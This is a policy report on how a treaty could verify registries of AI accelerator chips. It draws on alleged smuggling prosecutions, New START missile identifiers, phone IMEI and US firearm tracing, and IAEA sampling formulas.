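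IAPS makes a better argument for a treaty, which is that location checks can let owners prove claims about their chips without letting anyone monitor them unilaterally. Inspectors would need only the signature, the time it took and the public key they recorded at the first visit. They would not need Nvidia's data on how hard each chip is working or which disks are in the server. The two states could choose the landmarks together and check the signatures on their own computers. Each would still have to trust that the other's chips had no hidden functions. American inspectors would also first have to find out whether Huawei's Ascend chips can sign such a challenge.

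## Inspections that relied on serial labels

Since late 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described three cases in which smugglers allegedly used false labels or paperwork to get AI hardware into China. The cases concern export controls rather than a treaty, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. But the people who checked the hardware had to find out what it was and whether it was where its owner claimed, much as treaty inspectors would.

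### Replicas in a warehouse

In March 2026, US prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the server maker Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a broker. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the sales, so it may overstate what reached China. Prosecutors put the amount diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone at $510 million or more.

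Supermicro's files would have been wrong about the end user from the start, because the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly forged the documents behind them. Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. According to the indictment, as summarized in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the staff then put shipments on hold and began audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space for its servers.

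For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) describes how the defendants allegedly prepared for a stricter audit in August 2025 by filling the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas of Supermicro servers. Sun expected to need about 100 people, as well as forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance worker was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for.

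Afterwards, Sun texted Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. If each unit had been a real eight-chip server, the warehouses would have held 16,856 chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* attributes the count to Supermicro's compliance team instead. Gerut quotes the indictment more closely, so the figure is better evidence of Sun's claim than of an auditor's count.

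In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the replicas from August. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach serial number stickers on the replicas and their boxes, then repacked the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them. When the officer arrived, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm.

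It is unclear where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes workers taking them from the real servers. The prosecutors' press release says only that Sun and the broker removed and attached labels, and the real servers had already left for China. If the smugglers had kept the original stickers, unforgeable labels would have made no difference. They may instead have relabeled the August replicas to match a different shipment. In that case, one set of replicas could have passed for several sets of servers, as long as nobody inspected all the sets at once.

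Prosecutors have not said publicly whether anyone at either inspection tried to switch on a machine or read a serial number electronically. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes a replica that had "never been plugged in, never booted", but this seems to be the writer's embellishment. It is also unclear whether the December inspection fooled the officer. Supermicro (2026) said the schemes deceived federal authorities as well as its compliance team, but prosecutors call the December staging an attempt.

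At the illustrative return rate of 5 percent a year, an owner of 16,856 working chips would send back about 840 annually, and a lack of returns would be striking. The replicas also gave the buyer an innocent explanation for having no repairs, because chips still in their boxes do not wear out. It was suspicious, however, that a company had spent so much on servers and left them idle. An auditor could have asked why the servers were in warehouses if the buyer had leased data-center space for them.

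Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy charges and to obstructing justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) had already reported the plea on 10 October. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, and reports disagree about the new date. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives March 2027, while EconoTimes reported in December that Liaw was due in court on 3 May. Chang was still at large. Sun's plea makes the general account more credible, but it does not prove every detail in the indictment or settle the case against the other two.

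### Buyer approval and site visits in Taiwan

Nvidia and Supermicro also try to prevent diversion before delivery. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the requirements for servers with B300 chips, citing a statement by prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan. The buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers and submit documents about the end user and the intended use. It was not allowed to resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the site.

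In August 2026 the prosecutors indicted managers from several companies for allegedly getting around these rules. A server sales company called Flying Tiger had got onto Nvidia's list by means that the prosecutors did not disclose. It ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a data center run by Chief Telecom. The defendants allegedly knew that the site had too little electricity and network capacity for the servers. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly still told Nvidia that the required verification was complete, and Supermicro agreed to the sale.

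| Batch | Servers | What allegedly happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Sold to buyers in China |
| Second | 64 | Sold to buyers in China |
| Third | 64 | 8 went to Chinese buyers through Japan and Hong Kong; Taiwanese authorities seized 56 |

Chinese buyers therefore received 74 servers, or 592 chips if each server held eight. Of the first 66 servers, 50 went through Indonesia.

Unlike the smugglers in the Supermicro case, Flying Tiger did not need false labels to get its order approved. Even if every serial number had been correct, the vendors' files would still have listed 130 servers in a building that never housed them. An inspector who tested the chips at Supermicro's factory, even by challenging their device keys, would have confirmed that they were genuine but not learned where they were going.

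The lack of electricity was much easier to discover. An eight-chip B300 server can draw roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need about 1.8 megawatts, plus power for cooling. An inspector could ask the electricity company how much power the building was entitled to use and how much its existing equipment already used. Asking the data center would have been less useful, because prosecutors also indicted one of Chief Telecom's project managers. The sales staff were poor inspectors too, since they had an interest in making the sale, and two of the other defendants were sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch.

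The threshold of eight servers creates another gap. Eight ordinary B300 servers hold 64 chips, at least four times the 16 H100s above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration. A smuggler could also divide 130 servers into 17 orders, each too small to require a site visit. Nvidia would probably notice if one customer placed all 17 orders, but might not if 17 front companies placed one each. A treaty should therefore require visits based on the total number of chips delivered to a site or an owner, rather than the size of each order.

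### Real chips under an invented brand

In the Houston case, smugglers made real Nvidia hardware look like ordinary electronics, whereas the Supermicro replicas were worthless objects that passed for AI servers. An owner could use replicas to hide that listed chips are missing, and false brands to hide chips that are not on the list.

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) gives the most detailed account. Fox, a Commerce Department agent, swore the complaint against Benlin Yuan, the head of an IT company in Virginia. On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent visited a warehouse in New Jersey, where two men were unpacking Nvidia baseboards and removing Nvidia's labels or covering them with preprinted ones for a brand called Sandkyan. One of the men said this was for "export purposes". Agents searched for a company with that name and found none.

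The next day, agents found that the boxes had new serial numbers, bar codes and product numbers, and labels describing the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. Export declarations for earlier shipments by the same route used similar descriptions and stated that no license was needed. One shipment of 23 "adapter groups" went to a logistics company in Hong Kong. Fox believed these were Nvidia chips too, but the agents never saw the contents.

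With false descriptions like these, American sales files would still list the boards under their first buyer in the United States, and customs records would show no export of AI chips. If the new owner in China did not declare the boards, they would be missing from the Chinese list. An inspector who compared the American and Chinese lists would find no discrepancy until somebody visited the American buyer and asked to see the boards.

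The new labels also kept the Commerce Department from determining the part or model of 23 baseboards when it seized the goods. The agents probably had not powered up those boards by then, since a running board normally reports its model to the driver. But a loose baseboard cannot run without a compatible server, so a customs officer with a laptop could not have tested one on the spot.

The smugglers kept a better inventory. They believed that the undercover agent had stolen the boards and agreed to pay $1 million to get them back. Before paying, they sent six people to open every box and check it against a list, with photographs of Nvidia's labels and of the relabeled boards. The two inventories use different descriptions, but their totals agree:

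| Smugglers' list | Government's list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 unidentified baseboards |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes, each with 10 H200s |
| 2 servers and 29 motherboards | 31 servers |
| **179 items** | **179 items** |

The match suggests that the 23 unidentified boards were A100s, though Fox does not draw this conclusion. It also suggests that inspectors should look for private lists. People who disguise millions of dollars' worth of hardware still need to know what they have, and their lists may link each false identity to the real one.

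A second batch, of 85 A100s, was stored at Yuan's company. An associate wanted an employee there to cut off the Nvidia labels and attach false ones. Yuan allegedly objected that false labels would look suspicious. The employee, who was secretly helping the investigators, gave them the labels he had removed. Agents used his shipping papers to follow the chips to another warehouse, where the boxes carried labels for "contactor controllers". The agents later opened all 26 boxes and confirmed that the A100s were inside.

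The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. When KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) appeared in December, Hsu's sentencing was scheduled for February 2026. Yuan and another man, Fanyue Gong, were then in custody, and the charges against them were unproven.

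### Tracing a missing chip

Serial numbers do not seem to have led investigators to the missing hardware in the American cases. In Houston, the agents relied on an informant, an undercover officer and shipping papers, some of which they found in discarded packaging. In the Supermicro case, the best evidence prosecutors have released of the relabeling comes from the surveillance cameras.

Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew* describes an unproven claim that Cenly Chen, then a senior Supermicro executive, emailed Nvidia asking it to "release chips with serial numbers associated with the GPUs illegally diverted" to China. If this is true, someone had linked particular serial numbers to the diversion, and Nvidia may have been holding back hardware for that reason. But the shareholders' source was a former employee describing what was "widely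 known" in the company, which is weak evidence. Supermicro denies that Chen managed its relationship with Nvidia or decided how to distribute Nvidia's GPUs.

A serial list could be more useful in the dispute over Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* describes the company as the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US Justice Department was investigating it over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* reports that the company had hired outside lawyers to investigate the allegations.

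A visit by Nvidia to one of Megaspeed's sites would not settle whether Megaspeed still had all its chips, even if the number of servers was right. Nvidia has an interest in clearing a large customer, and a company with several sites could move servers between visits. An independent inspector with a list of every chip that Nvidia and the server makers had supplied would provide more convincing evidence. The inspector could challenge the chips at all the sites on the same day and ask about any that did not respond. If Megaspeed had all its chips, it could prove this without opening its customer files. If some were missing, investigators would have their serial numbers and could watch for them in repair records and later seizures.

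Inspections that rely on serial labels depend on vendors handing over complete files. Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation. Supermicro disputes this, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. A treaty would need to require vendors to provide their records by a fixed date, because a delay of months would give smugglers time to prepare.

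### Checks that labels cannot replace

The table applies some possible checks to each case. For Keelung, we assume the inspector visits the declared data center after the delivery date, except where the table mentions the time before the sale.

| Check | Supermicro replicas | Keelung resale | Houston relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes or servers | Misses it | Exposes it | Misses it |
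| Compare outside labels with the vendor's list | Misses it if the labels match | Exposes it | May show unknown numbers, but not what the boards are |
| Open the machine or box and examine the boards | Probably exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it if the inspector knows the boards |
| Switch on the hardware and read the stored numbers | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it, and gives the original numbers |
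| Challenge the device keys | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it for the H200s, but not the A100s |
| Check the site's power supply | Might raise doubts about the leases | Exposes it before the sale | Misses it |

Reading more labels would not have exposed the replicas. If every replica had a sticker that matched the sales file, an auditor could have scanned all 2,107 without finding an error. Looking up the numbers in the vendor's database would not have helped either, because they belonged to real servers that Supermicro had sold.

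Copied serial numbers can also deceive retailers. In a case about iPads and AirPods, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a group bought genuine devices, then returned counterfeits with the same serial numbers in the original packaging. Because the numbers matched the store's sales, the group could get refunds and export the genuine devices to China.

Switching on a machine is a much better test, but it may be difficult in a warehouse. An eight-chip server can draw 10 kilowatts or more under load, which an ordinary socket cannot supply. Inspectors could start by connecting a server to standby power, which is enough to run its management controller. A replica without working electronics would not respond. Inspectors could then take a few randomly chosen machines to a data center and start them fully.

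Smugglers would adapt if inspectors did this regularly. They could put a cheap computer inside each replica and program it to report the serial numbers of eight H200s. Device keys would defeat this, as long as the inspectors also guarded against relays. For A100s and older chips, inspectors could instead open the case, compare the boards with a reference model and run a calculation that only the real hardware could finish in time.

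These tests work only if the inspector carries them out. In the Supermicro case, a friendly employee allegedly conducted one audit and the compliance worker was away during another. In Keelung, people inside the vendors allegedly vouched for the site. An inspection agency can reduce this risk by choosing its inspectors at short notice and forbidding them to accept hospitality from the owner. It can also send the device-key challenges from its headquarters, through a landmark near the site, and have headquarters check the timed replies. A corrupt inspector who can stage a photograph or copy a list of serial numbers still cannot forge the signatures in those replies.

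## How serial-number registries have worked for missiles, phones and firearms

Governments and companies have long used serial numbers to track missiles, phones and guns, and designers of a chip registry can learn from all three. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, tested whether rivals can check each other's weapons against a shared list. Mobile phones show what happens when people can copy a stored number. American firearms show how far commercial records reach after the first sale.

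All three differ a lot from accelerators. The figures below are rough.

| | AI accelerators | New START missiles and bombers | Mobile phones | US firearms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Millions | Under 1,600 launchers and bombers, plus spare missiles | More than a billion sold each year | Hundreds of millions |
| Size | Fits in a bag | Often longer than a bus | Fits in a pocket | One person can carry it |
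| Usual price | Tens of thousands of dollars | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Hundreds of dollars | Hundreds of dollars |
| Makers | A few chip designers | Each state's own arms industry | Many brands | More than 20,000 licensed US manufacturers |
| Resale | Legal in many countries | None | Very common | Common, often between private owners |

### Missiles under New START

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011 to February 2026, limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,549 warheads, and 759 launchers and bombers in September 2022, and the United States declared 662, 1,419 and 800 in March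 2023.

Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, including spare missiles in storage. Launchers had no number of their own and only displayed the number of the missile inside. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* and the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describe how the system worked:

1. The owner marked a number on the missile's first stage, using whatever technology it liked, and could never change it. For bombers, the United States planned to use the existing tail numbers.
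2. If the missile was in a canister, the owner repeated the number on the outside. For a deployed missile, it also displayed the number on or near the launcher, so that inspectors could read it without anyone removing the missile.
3. Each side gave the other its list of identifiers and updated its data every six months.
4. Between updates, the sides notified each other of changes. If a crew took a missile out of its launcher for maintenance, the owner had five days to report it. For a new solid-fueled missile, notice was due 48 hours before it left the factory, which helped the other side follow it by satellite.
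5. Inspectors flew in and had up to four hours after landing to name the site they wanted to see. The host then had to restrict movements there.
6. At the site, inspectors could read the identifiers of the spare missiles, with a few exceptions for test launchers, and of any deployed missile they had chosen for a closer look. They compared the numbers with the shared database.

An inspector who found a missile with no entry in the database would have had immediate evidence of a violation. The factory notice also put new missiles in the database before they could be hidden elsewhere in the country. A chip register could require the same notice, but Taiwan would have to cooperate because most of the factories that make advanced AI chips are there.

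START I, New START's predecessor, identified missiles by the serial numbers their factories had already given them. The State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines the identifier as a "production number, or a copy thereof", and applies it only to long-range missiles for mobile launchers. Negotiators later extended the system to more weapons. Baker finds the same pattern across nuclear arms control, where all the strongest verification systems succeeded weaker ones. States could likewise begin a chip register with their largest data centers.

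Neither treaty required serial numbers that were hard to copy. This mattered less for missiles, because a convincing fake is difficult to build and inspectors could also measure a missile to confirm its type. New START also limited how many weapons each side had, so a side that cheated would have been tempted to have more than it listed. Pretending that an absent missile was present would only have used up part of its allowance.

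Under New START, a launch canister counted as containing a missile from when it first left its loading facility until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. An empty canister could therefore count against its owner. A chip treaty could similarly count every eight-chip server as full, which would discourage operators from hiding extra chips in servers they had declared half empty. But the rule would help an operator that had secretly sold chips, because its servers would still count as full. Chip inspectors therefore need stronger proof of identity, such as a device key, than missile inspectors did.

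A chip registry would also operate on a much larger scale than New START. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By 1 February 2023 the two sides had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, or about 2,100 notifications a year. Some of these concerned inspections and missile launches rather than changes to the list. If 5 percent of a million chips needed replacing each year, repairs alone would cause 100,000 changes, two for each replacement. Software could easily handle this many reports, but officials could not approve each one in advance, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require for transfers.

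Baker found no known major failure in the verification systems of New START, START I and the INF Treaty on shorter-range missiles. These systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation, but at most a few attempts are known, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

### When the inspections stopped

The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors out of the country. The US government disputed this. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States began withholding its own data in March and its notifications in June.

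As a result, the State Department could no longer certify in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) that Russia was complying. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. Russia's last declared count was one warhead below that limit. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

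Warhead inspections under New START are only indirect evidence about serial lists, because the treaty gave warheads no unique identifiers. Russia declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and up to ten times a year American inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The State Department thought the risk of discovery helped deter false declarations, and that deterrent ended when the inspections did.

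A similar breakdown would probably do more damage to a chip register. The United States could still watch Russian silos and submarine bases by satellite, but a satellite image of a data center does not show how many chips are inside. The last list would also go out of date quickly. If 5 percent of chips were replaced each year, about 14 percent of the entries would be wrong after three years, before counting any purchases or sales. States could reduce the damage by exchanging lists often, so that the last one before a dispute was recent.

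### Phones with copied numbers

A mobile phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), which the network can read when the phone connects. The first eight digits identify the model, the next six identify the unit, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others to catch typing errors. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, oversees the model codes and keeps a database of them.

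The six-digit serial number in a phone's IMEI allows a million phones per model code. A network can use the code to look up the model, but not to check whether the manufacturer ever made that particular phone. A forger can therefore pick an unused number in a genuine range and calculate the correct check digit. Chip inspectors would face the same problem if they checked only that a serial number had the right format. They need the manufacturer's list of the numbers it issued.

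Networks mainly use IMEIs either to block phones reported stolen, using a blocklist, or to refuse service to any unregistered phone, using an allowlist. Pakistan's national system, DIRBS, gives the owner of an unregistered phone 60 days from its first use on a local network to register it. An allowlist produces a much more complete registry, because owners must register their phones or lose service. The closest equivalent for chips would be for makers to refuse to repair unregistered hardware or supply software for it.

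But an allowlist also makes every registered number worth copying. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut reported that more than 13,500 phones of one brand were using the same IMEI. In a register with one entry per number, they would have looked like a single phone. Blocking the number would have cut off thousands of people, many of whom probably didn't know anything was wrong. The number alone could not show which phone, if any, it had been assigned to.

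If inspectors received the same chip serial number from two buildings at once, they would likewise need a device-key challenge or a physical examination to tell which chip, if either, was genuine.

Duplicate serial numbers are easier to find among phones than among chips because a phone is of little use without a network. Network operators see the numbers of the phones they serve and can compare records. A chip can train models for years in a building with no internet connection. If the real chip is in a secret data center and a fake with its number is in a declared one, that number may never appear twice in the same records.

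### Firearms and the first buyer

Tracing a gun in the United States means following commercial records much like those of chip vendors. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires manufacturers and importers to mark each gun with a serial number, and licensed dealers to record every gun they acquire and sell. Ordinary guns have no central electronic register. Congress restricted the collection of dealers' records in 1986, and in 2012 it permanently barred the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from spending money to centralize them.

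ATF therefore asks the companies about one gun at a time. ATF's *National Tracing Center Overview* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. Police recover a gun and send ATF a description, including the maker, model and serial number.
2. ATF checks the description against its reference tables. Police initially misidentify about 30 percent of guns, and ATF can resolve most of the discrepancies.
3. ATF looks for a match in records it already has, such as theft reports and earlier traces.
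4. If there is none, it contacts the manufacturer or importer, which looks up the wholesaler it sold the gun to. The wholesaler names the dealer, and the dealer names the buyer. Each company has 24 hours to reply.
5. If one of them has closed, ATF searches the records that the company had to hand over when it went out of business.

ATF's National Tracing Center received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the agency's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. The best measure of success is the share of guns traced to a buyer. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that 411,207 of the 515,121 guns recovered in the United States in 2023 were traced to a buyer, or about 80 percent, up from 75 percent in 2017.

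ATF's other published rates measure different things. It "completed" 84 percent of traces in 2021, but it counts a trace as complete once it has confirmed the manufacturer or importer, even if nobody finds the buyer. In a fact sheet defending the tracing center, ATF (2026) claims that roughly 75 percent of requests produce a lead that police can use, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the figure.

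Bad descriptions of the gun are a common reason that firearm traces fail. In 2021 they stopped 48,164 traces, or 8.5 percent, and guns made before the 1968 law accounted for another 3.2 percent. A chip register would have similar trouble if people typed in serial numbers by hand.

ATF used records from closed firearms businesses to complete traces for 46 percent of the requests it received in 2022 and 2023. Companies must send these records within 30 days of closing. A chip treaty would need a similar rule, because a front company can buy servers, sell them and disappear within months. In 2021 ATF received 65 million pages from closed businesses and had a backlog of 47 million pages, so the treaty should also require electronic files in a standard format.

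### Resale and borders

A successful trace usually leads to the first retail buyer, who often no longer has the gun. Of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, 13 percent were found with that buyer and 56 percent with someone else. For the remaining 31 percent, police did not know who had possessed the gun. Among guns with a known possessor, about 19 percent were still with the buyer.

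Crime guns have probably changed hands more often than guns in general, so a smaller share of them would still be with their first buyer. But inspectors would most want to trace chips found somewhere they should not be, and those chips would probably have changed hands too. Inspectors would then have to ask the first buyer where the chip went. For guns traced in 2023, the median time between the last known sale by a licensed business and recovery by police was 2.9 years. A chip could pass through several brokers in that time.

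ATF can sometimes follow a gun further if an owner sells it back to a dealer, and it calls the next buyer the "last known purchaser". Some dealers must also report the used guns they take in, without naming any buyers. This rule applies to dealers with at least 25 guns traced in a year, counting only guns that police recovered within three years of sale. These reports have helped complete only about 3 percent of traces in recent years. A similar reporting rule might be more useful for chips, because dealers and brokers are likely to handle many of the larger sales of used servers.

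Tracing is less successful across borders. ATF traced 36 percent of the guns recovered in Mexico in 2022 and 2023 to an American buyer, though some of the others may never have been sold in the United States. Inspectors will often find chips in a different country from the one where the sales files are kept, so vendors in both countries would need a legal duty to answer trace requests.

Some guns never enter the records because people make them privately. Everytown (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites ATF figures showing that police recovered 92,702 of these guns and submitted them for tracing between 2017 and 2023. It puts their share at 4 percent of crime guns, though ATF's total of 2.96 million crime guns for those years would make it about 3 percent. Chips are easier to account for in this respect because nobody can make an H100 at home.

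A single trace can be useful when investigators combine it with others. In Atlanta, ATF began with a dealer's report of young men paying cash for guns in bulk. Investigators traced about 116 guns, found more dealers and more people buying on behalf of others, and uncovered a group smuggling guns to Mexico. Similarly, if inspectors traced several seized servers to different companies that had all used the same reseller, they could look for other servers the reseller had sold.

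### Keeping the records with the companies

Gun dealers can lose their licenses for keeping bad records, but mistakes are still common. In the 2025 fiscal year, ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections, about one for every 15 licensees. More than half found no violations. Even so, ATF cited failures to keep accurate, complete and timely records of guns acquired and sold 40,763 times. Companies that sell AI servers keep warranty files mainly for their own convenience, so inspectors should expect errors there too.

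Chip inspectors would have far fewer companies to inspect than gun inspectors do. The United States has 21,367 licensed gun manufacturers and 46,072 ordinary dealers, while two designers account for most of the high-end AI chips sold on the open market. Inspectors could realistically examine all the records of the designers and the main server makers, and only sample those of the resellers.

A legal deadline also seems to work. If a gun dealer does not answer within 24 hours, ATF can require it to hand over three years of records and then send more every month. As of its 2023 overview, ATF had not needed to do this since 2002. Singapore's complaint about Supermicro suggests that server makers might need similar pressure.

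ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025) describes NTC Connect, a voluntary system that lets ATF search the sales records of many large manufacturers, importers and wholesalers by serial number. ATF receives the record for the gun with that number, while the rest of the data stays with the company. Nvidia and Dell could offer treaty inspectors the same service, which they might accept more readily than handing over their customer lists.

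The drawback is that inspectors could ask only about chips whose serial numbers they already had. ATF's 80 percent success rate likewise applies only to guns that police have already found. To find chips that a state had left out of its declaration, inspectors would still need the vendor's whole list. The vendor would also learn from separate queries which chips the inspectors were interested in, and an employee could warn the customer.

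## Checking that the listed chips are there

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, describes in a technical manual how inspectors pick items at random from a facility's own list, find them, and check that each one roughly matches its entry. Chip inspectors could do the same, but somebody would first have to combine the vendors' files into a list with one entry per chip.

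### Matching a chip to a server and a site

An entry needs enough information for an inspector to walk to the chip and test whether it is the right one.

| Field | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|
| Module's serial number and part number | Nvidia's shipment file, or the label |
| Number of chips the serial number covers | The part number |
| Public device key, or "none" for an A100 | The chip itself, at the first visit |
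| Server's serial number, and the slot | The server maker's build record, then readings from the machine |
| Owner | Sales and support files |
| Building, room and rack | The operator's asset database |
| Status: in service, spare, in repair, in transit or scrapped | The operator |
| Date of the last change, and the document behind it | Whoever made the change |

Suppose Nvidia's shipment file shows that module 1041 went to Dell in March. Dell's build record places the module in slot 6 of server S77, and its support file lists a company in Frankfurt as the owner of S77. The company's asset database places S77 in rack 12. Inspectors can match the four files by the two serial numbers, then check whether module 1041 is in slot 6 of S77, in rack 12.

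Some joins will fail for ordinary reasons. Spreadsheets drop leading zeros, and a build record may give only the baseboard's number, so inspectors have to get the eight module numbers from the running server. If a technician has moved a module since the sale, the reading from the machine is newer than the build record. The entry should keep both pairings, along with the repair ticket that explains the change.

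The IAEA's safeguards glossary states that two batches of nuclear material in the same accounting area cannot have the same identifier at the same time. A chip register would need to apply this rule worldwide, because otherwise two sites could each list the same chip.

### A worked book inventory

Suppose an operator buys 10,000 H100s and gives inspectors its records at the end of the year:

| Event | Change | Chips on the books |
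|---|---|---|
| Vendor ships chips to the operator | +10,000 | 10,000 |
| Operator returns faulty chips | −400 | 9,600 |
| Replacements arrive | +380 | 9,980 |
| Operator scraps chips on site | −150 | 9,830 |
| Operator sells chips | −200 | 9,630 |

The book inventory is 9,630, but the vendor's files will still show 10,000 chips with this owner if it has shipped all 400 replacements and nobody has told it about the scrapping or the sale. The gap of 370 is made up of 20 replacements in transit, 150 scrapped chips and 200 sold ones. For each group, inspectors can ask for the serial numbers and a document from somebody other than the operator, such as the carrier or the buyer.

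Chips in transit can also be missing from every list. If a seller removes 200 chips from its list on the day they leave and the buyer adds them a week later, nobody lists them for that week. A register can prevent this by keeping them on the seller's list, marked "in transit", until the buyer confirms delivery. The IAEA similarly matches each reported shipment of nuclear material with a reported receipt, and sends states a statement of the results twice a year.

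According to the glossary, the books and the physical inventory should match exactly at sites that hold countable items, and any difference is a problem to investigate. At plants that process powder or liquid, the two can differ because measurements are never exact. Chips are countable, so measurement error cannot explain why an operator is three chips short.

Scrapping is probably the easiest entry to abuse. An operator could sell 150 working chips and record them as destroyed, and the books would still balance. The IAEA warns that operators can use unverified discards, losses and corrections to hide a diversion. Inspectors would therefore want to see the scrapped boards, or a certificate from someone who has seen them.

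Wrong serial numbers are harder to notice than wrong totals. Suppose a clerk mistypes 30 of the 380 replacement numbers. The total is still 9,630, but 30 entries match no chip, and the serial numbers of the 30 chips they should describe are missing from the list. If inspectors checked 300 entries at random, they would have about a 61 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 30 wrong entries, and an honest operator would then have to explain the mismatch.

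Operators should therefore compare the whole list with readings from their machines before submitting it. They will still find mistakes afterwards. The IAEA requires every correction to a nuclear account to identify the entry it corrects, and that rule seems right for chips too. Inspectors can then see what changed and when, and should look into any large batch of corrections made just before a visit.

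### How many entries to check

The list has *N* entries, of which *D* are false, and inspectors check a sample of *n*. Assuming for now that a check always exposes a false entry, inspectors fail to find one only if all *D* are outside the sample.

One false entry escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does, *N* − 1 entries remain, and *n* of them are still in the sample, so the next false entry escapes with probability 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1). Continuing in this way for all *D* gives

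*P(miss all) = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))*

The denominators run from *N* down to *N* − *D* + 1, so their average is *N* − (*D* − 1)/2. Using the average in every factor gives a close approximation:

*P(miss all) ≈ (1 − n ÷ (N − (D − 1)/2))^D*

If inspectors accept a probability *b* of missing every false entry, they can set this expression equal to *b* and solve for the sample size:

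*n ≈ (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − b^(1/D))*

The IAEA's technical manual contains the same formula, along with a shorter one that the agency uses as its basic rule:

*n = N × (1 − b^(1/D))*

For a list of 100,000 chips and a 5 percent chance of missing everything, the two give almost the same answers:

| False entries | Share of the list | Checks, longer formula | Checks, shorter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
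| 1,000 | 1% | 298 | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,886 | 25,887 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 | 95,000 |

Krieger and Burr tested the shorter formula against an exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The exact method saved at most three checks in every case relevant to nuclear safeguards. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* provides tables of exact sample sizes for smaller inventories, up to 15,000 items.

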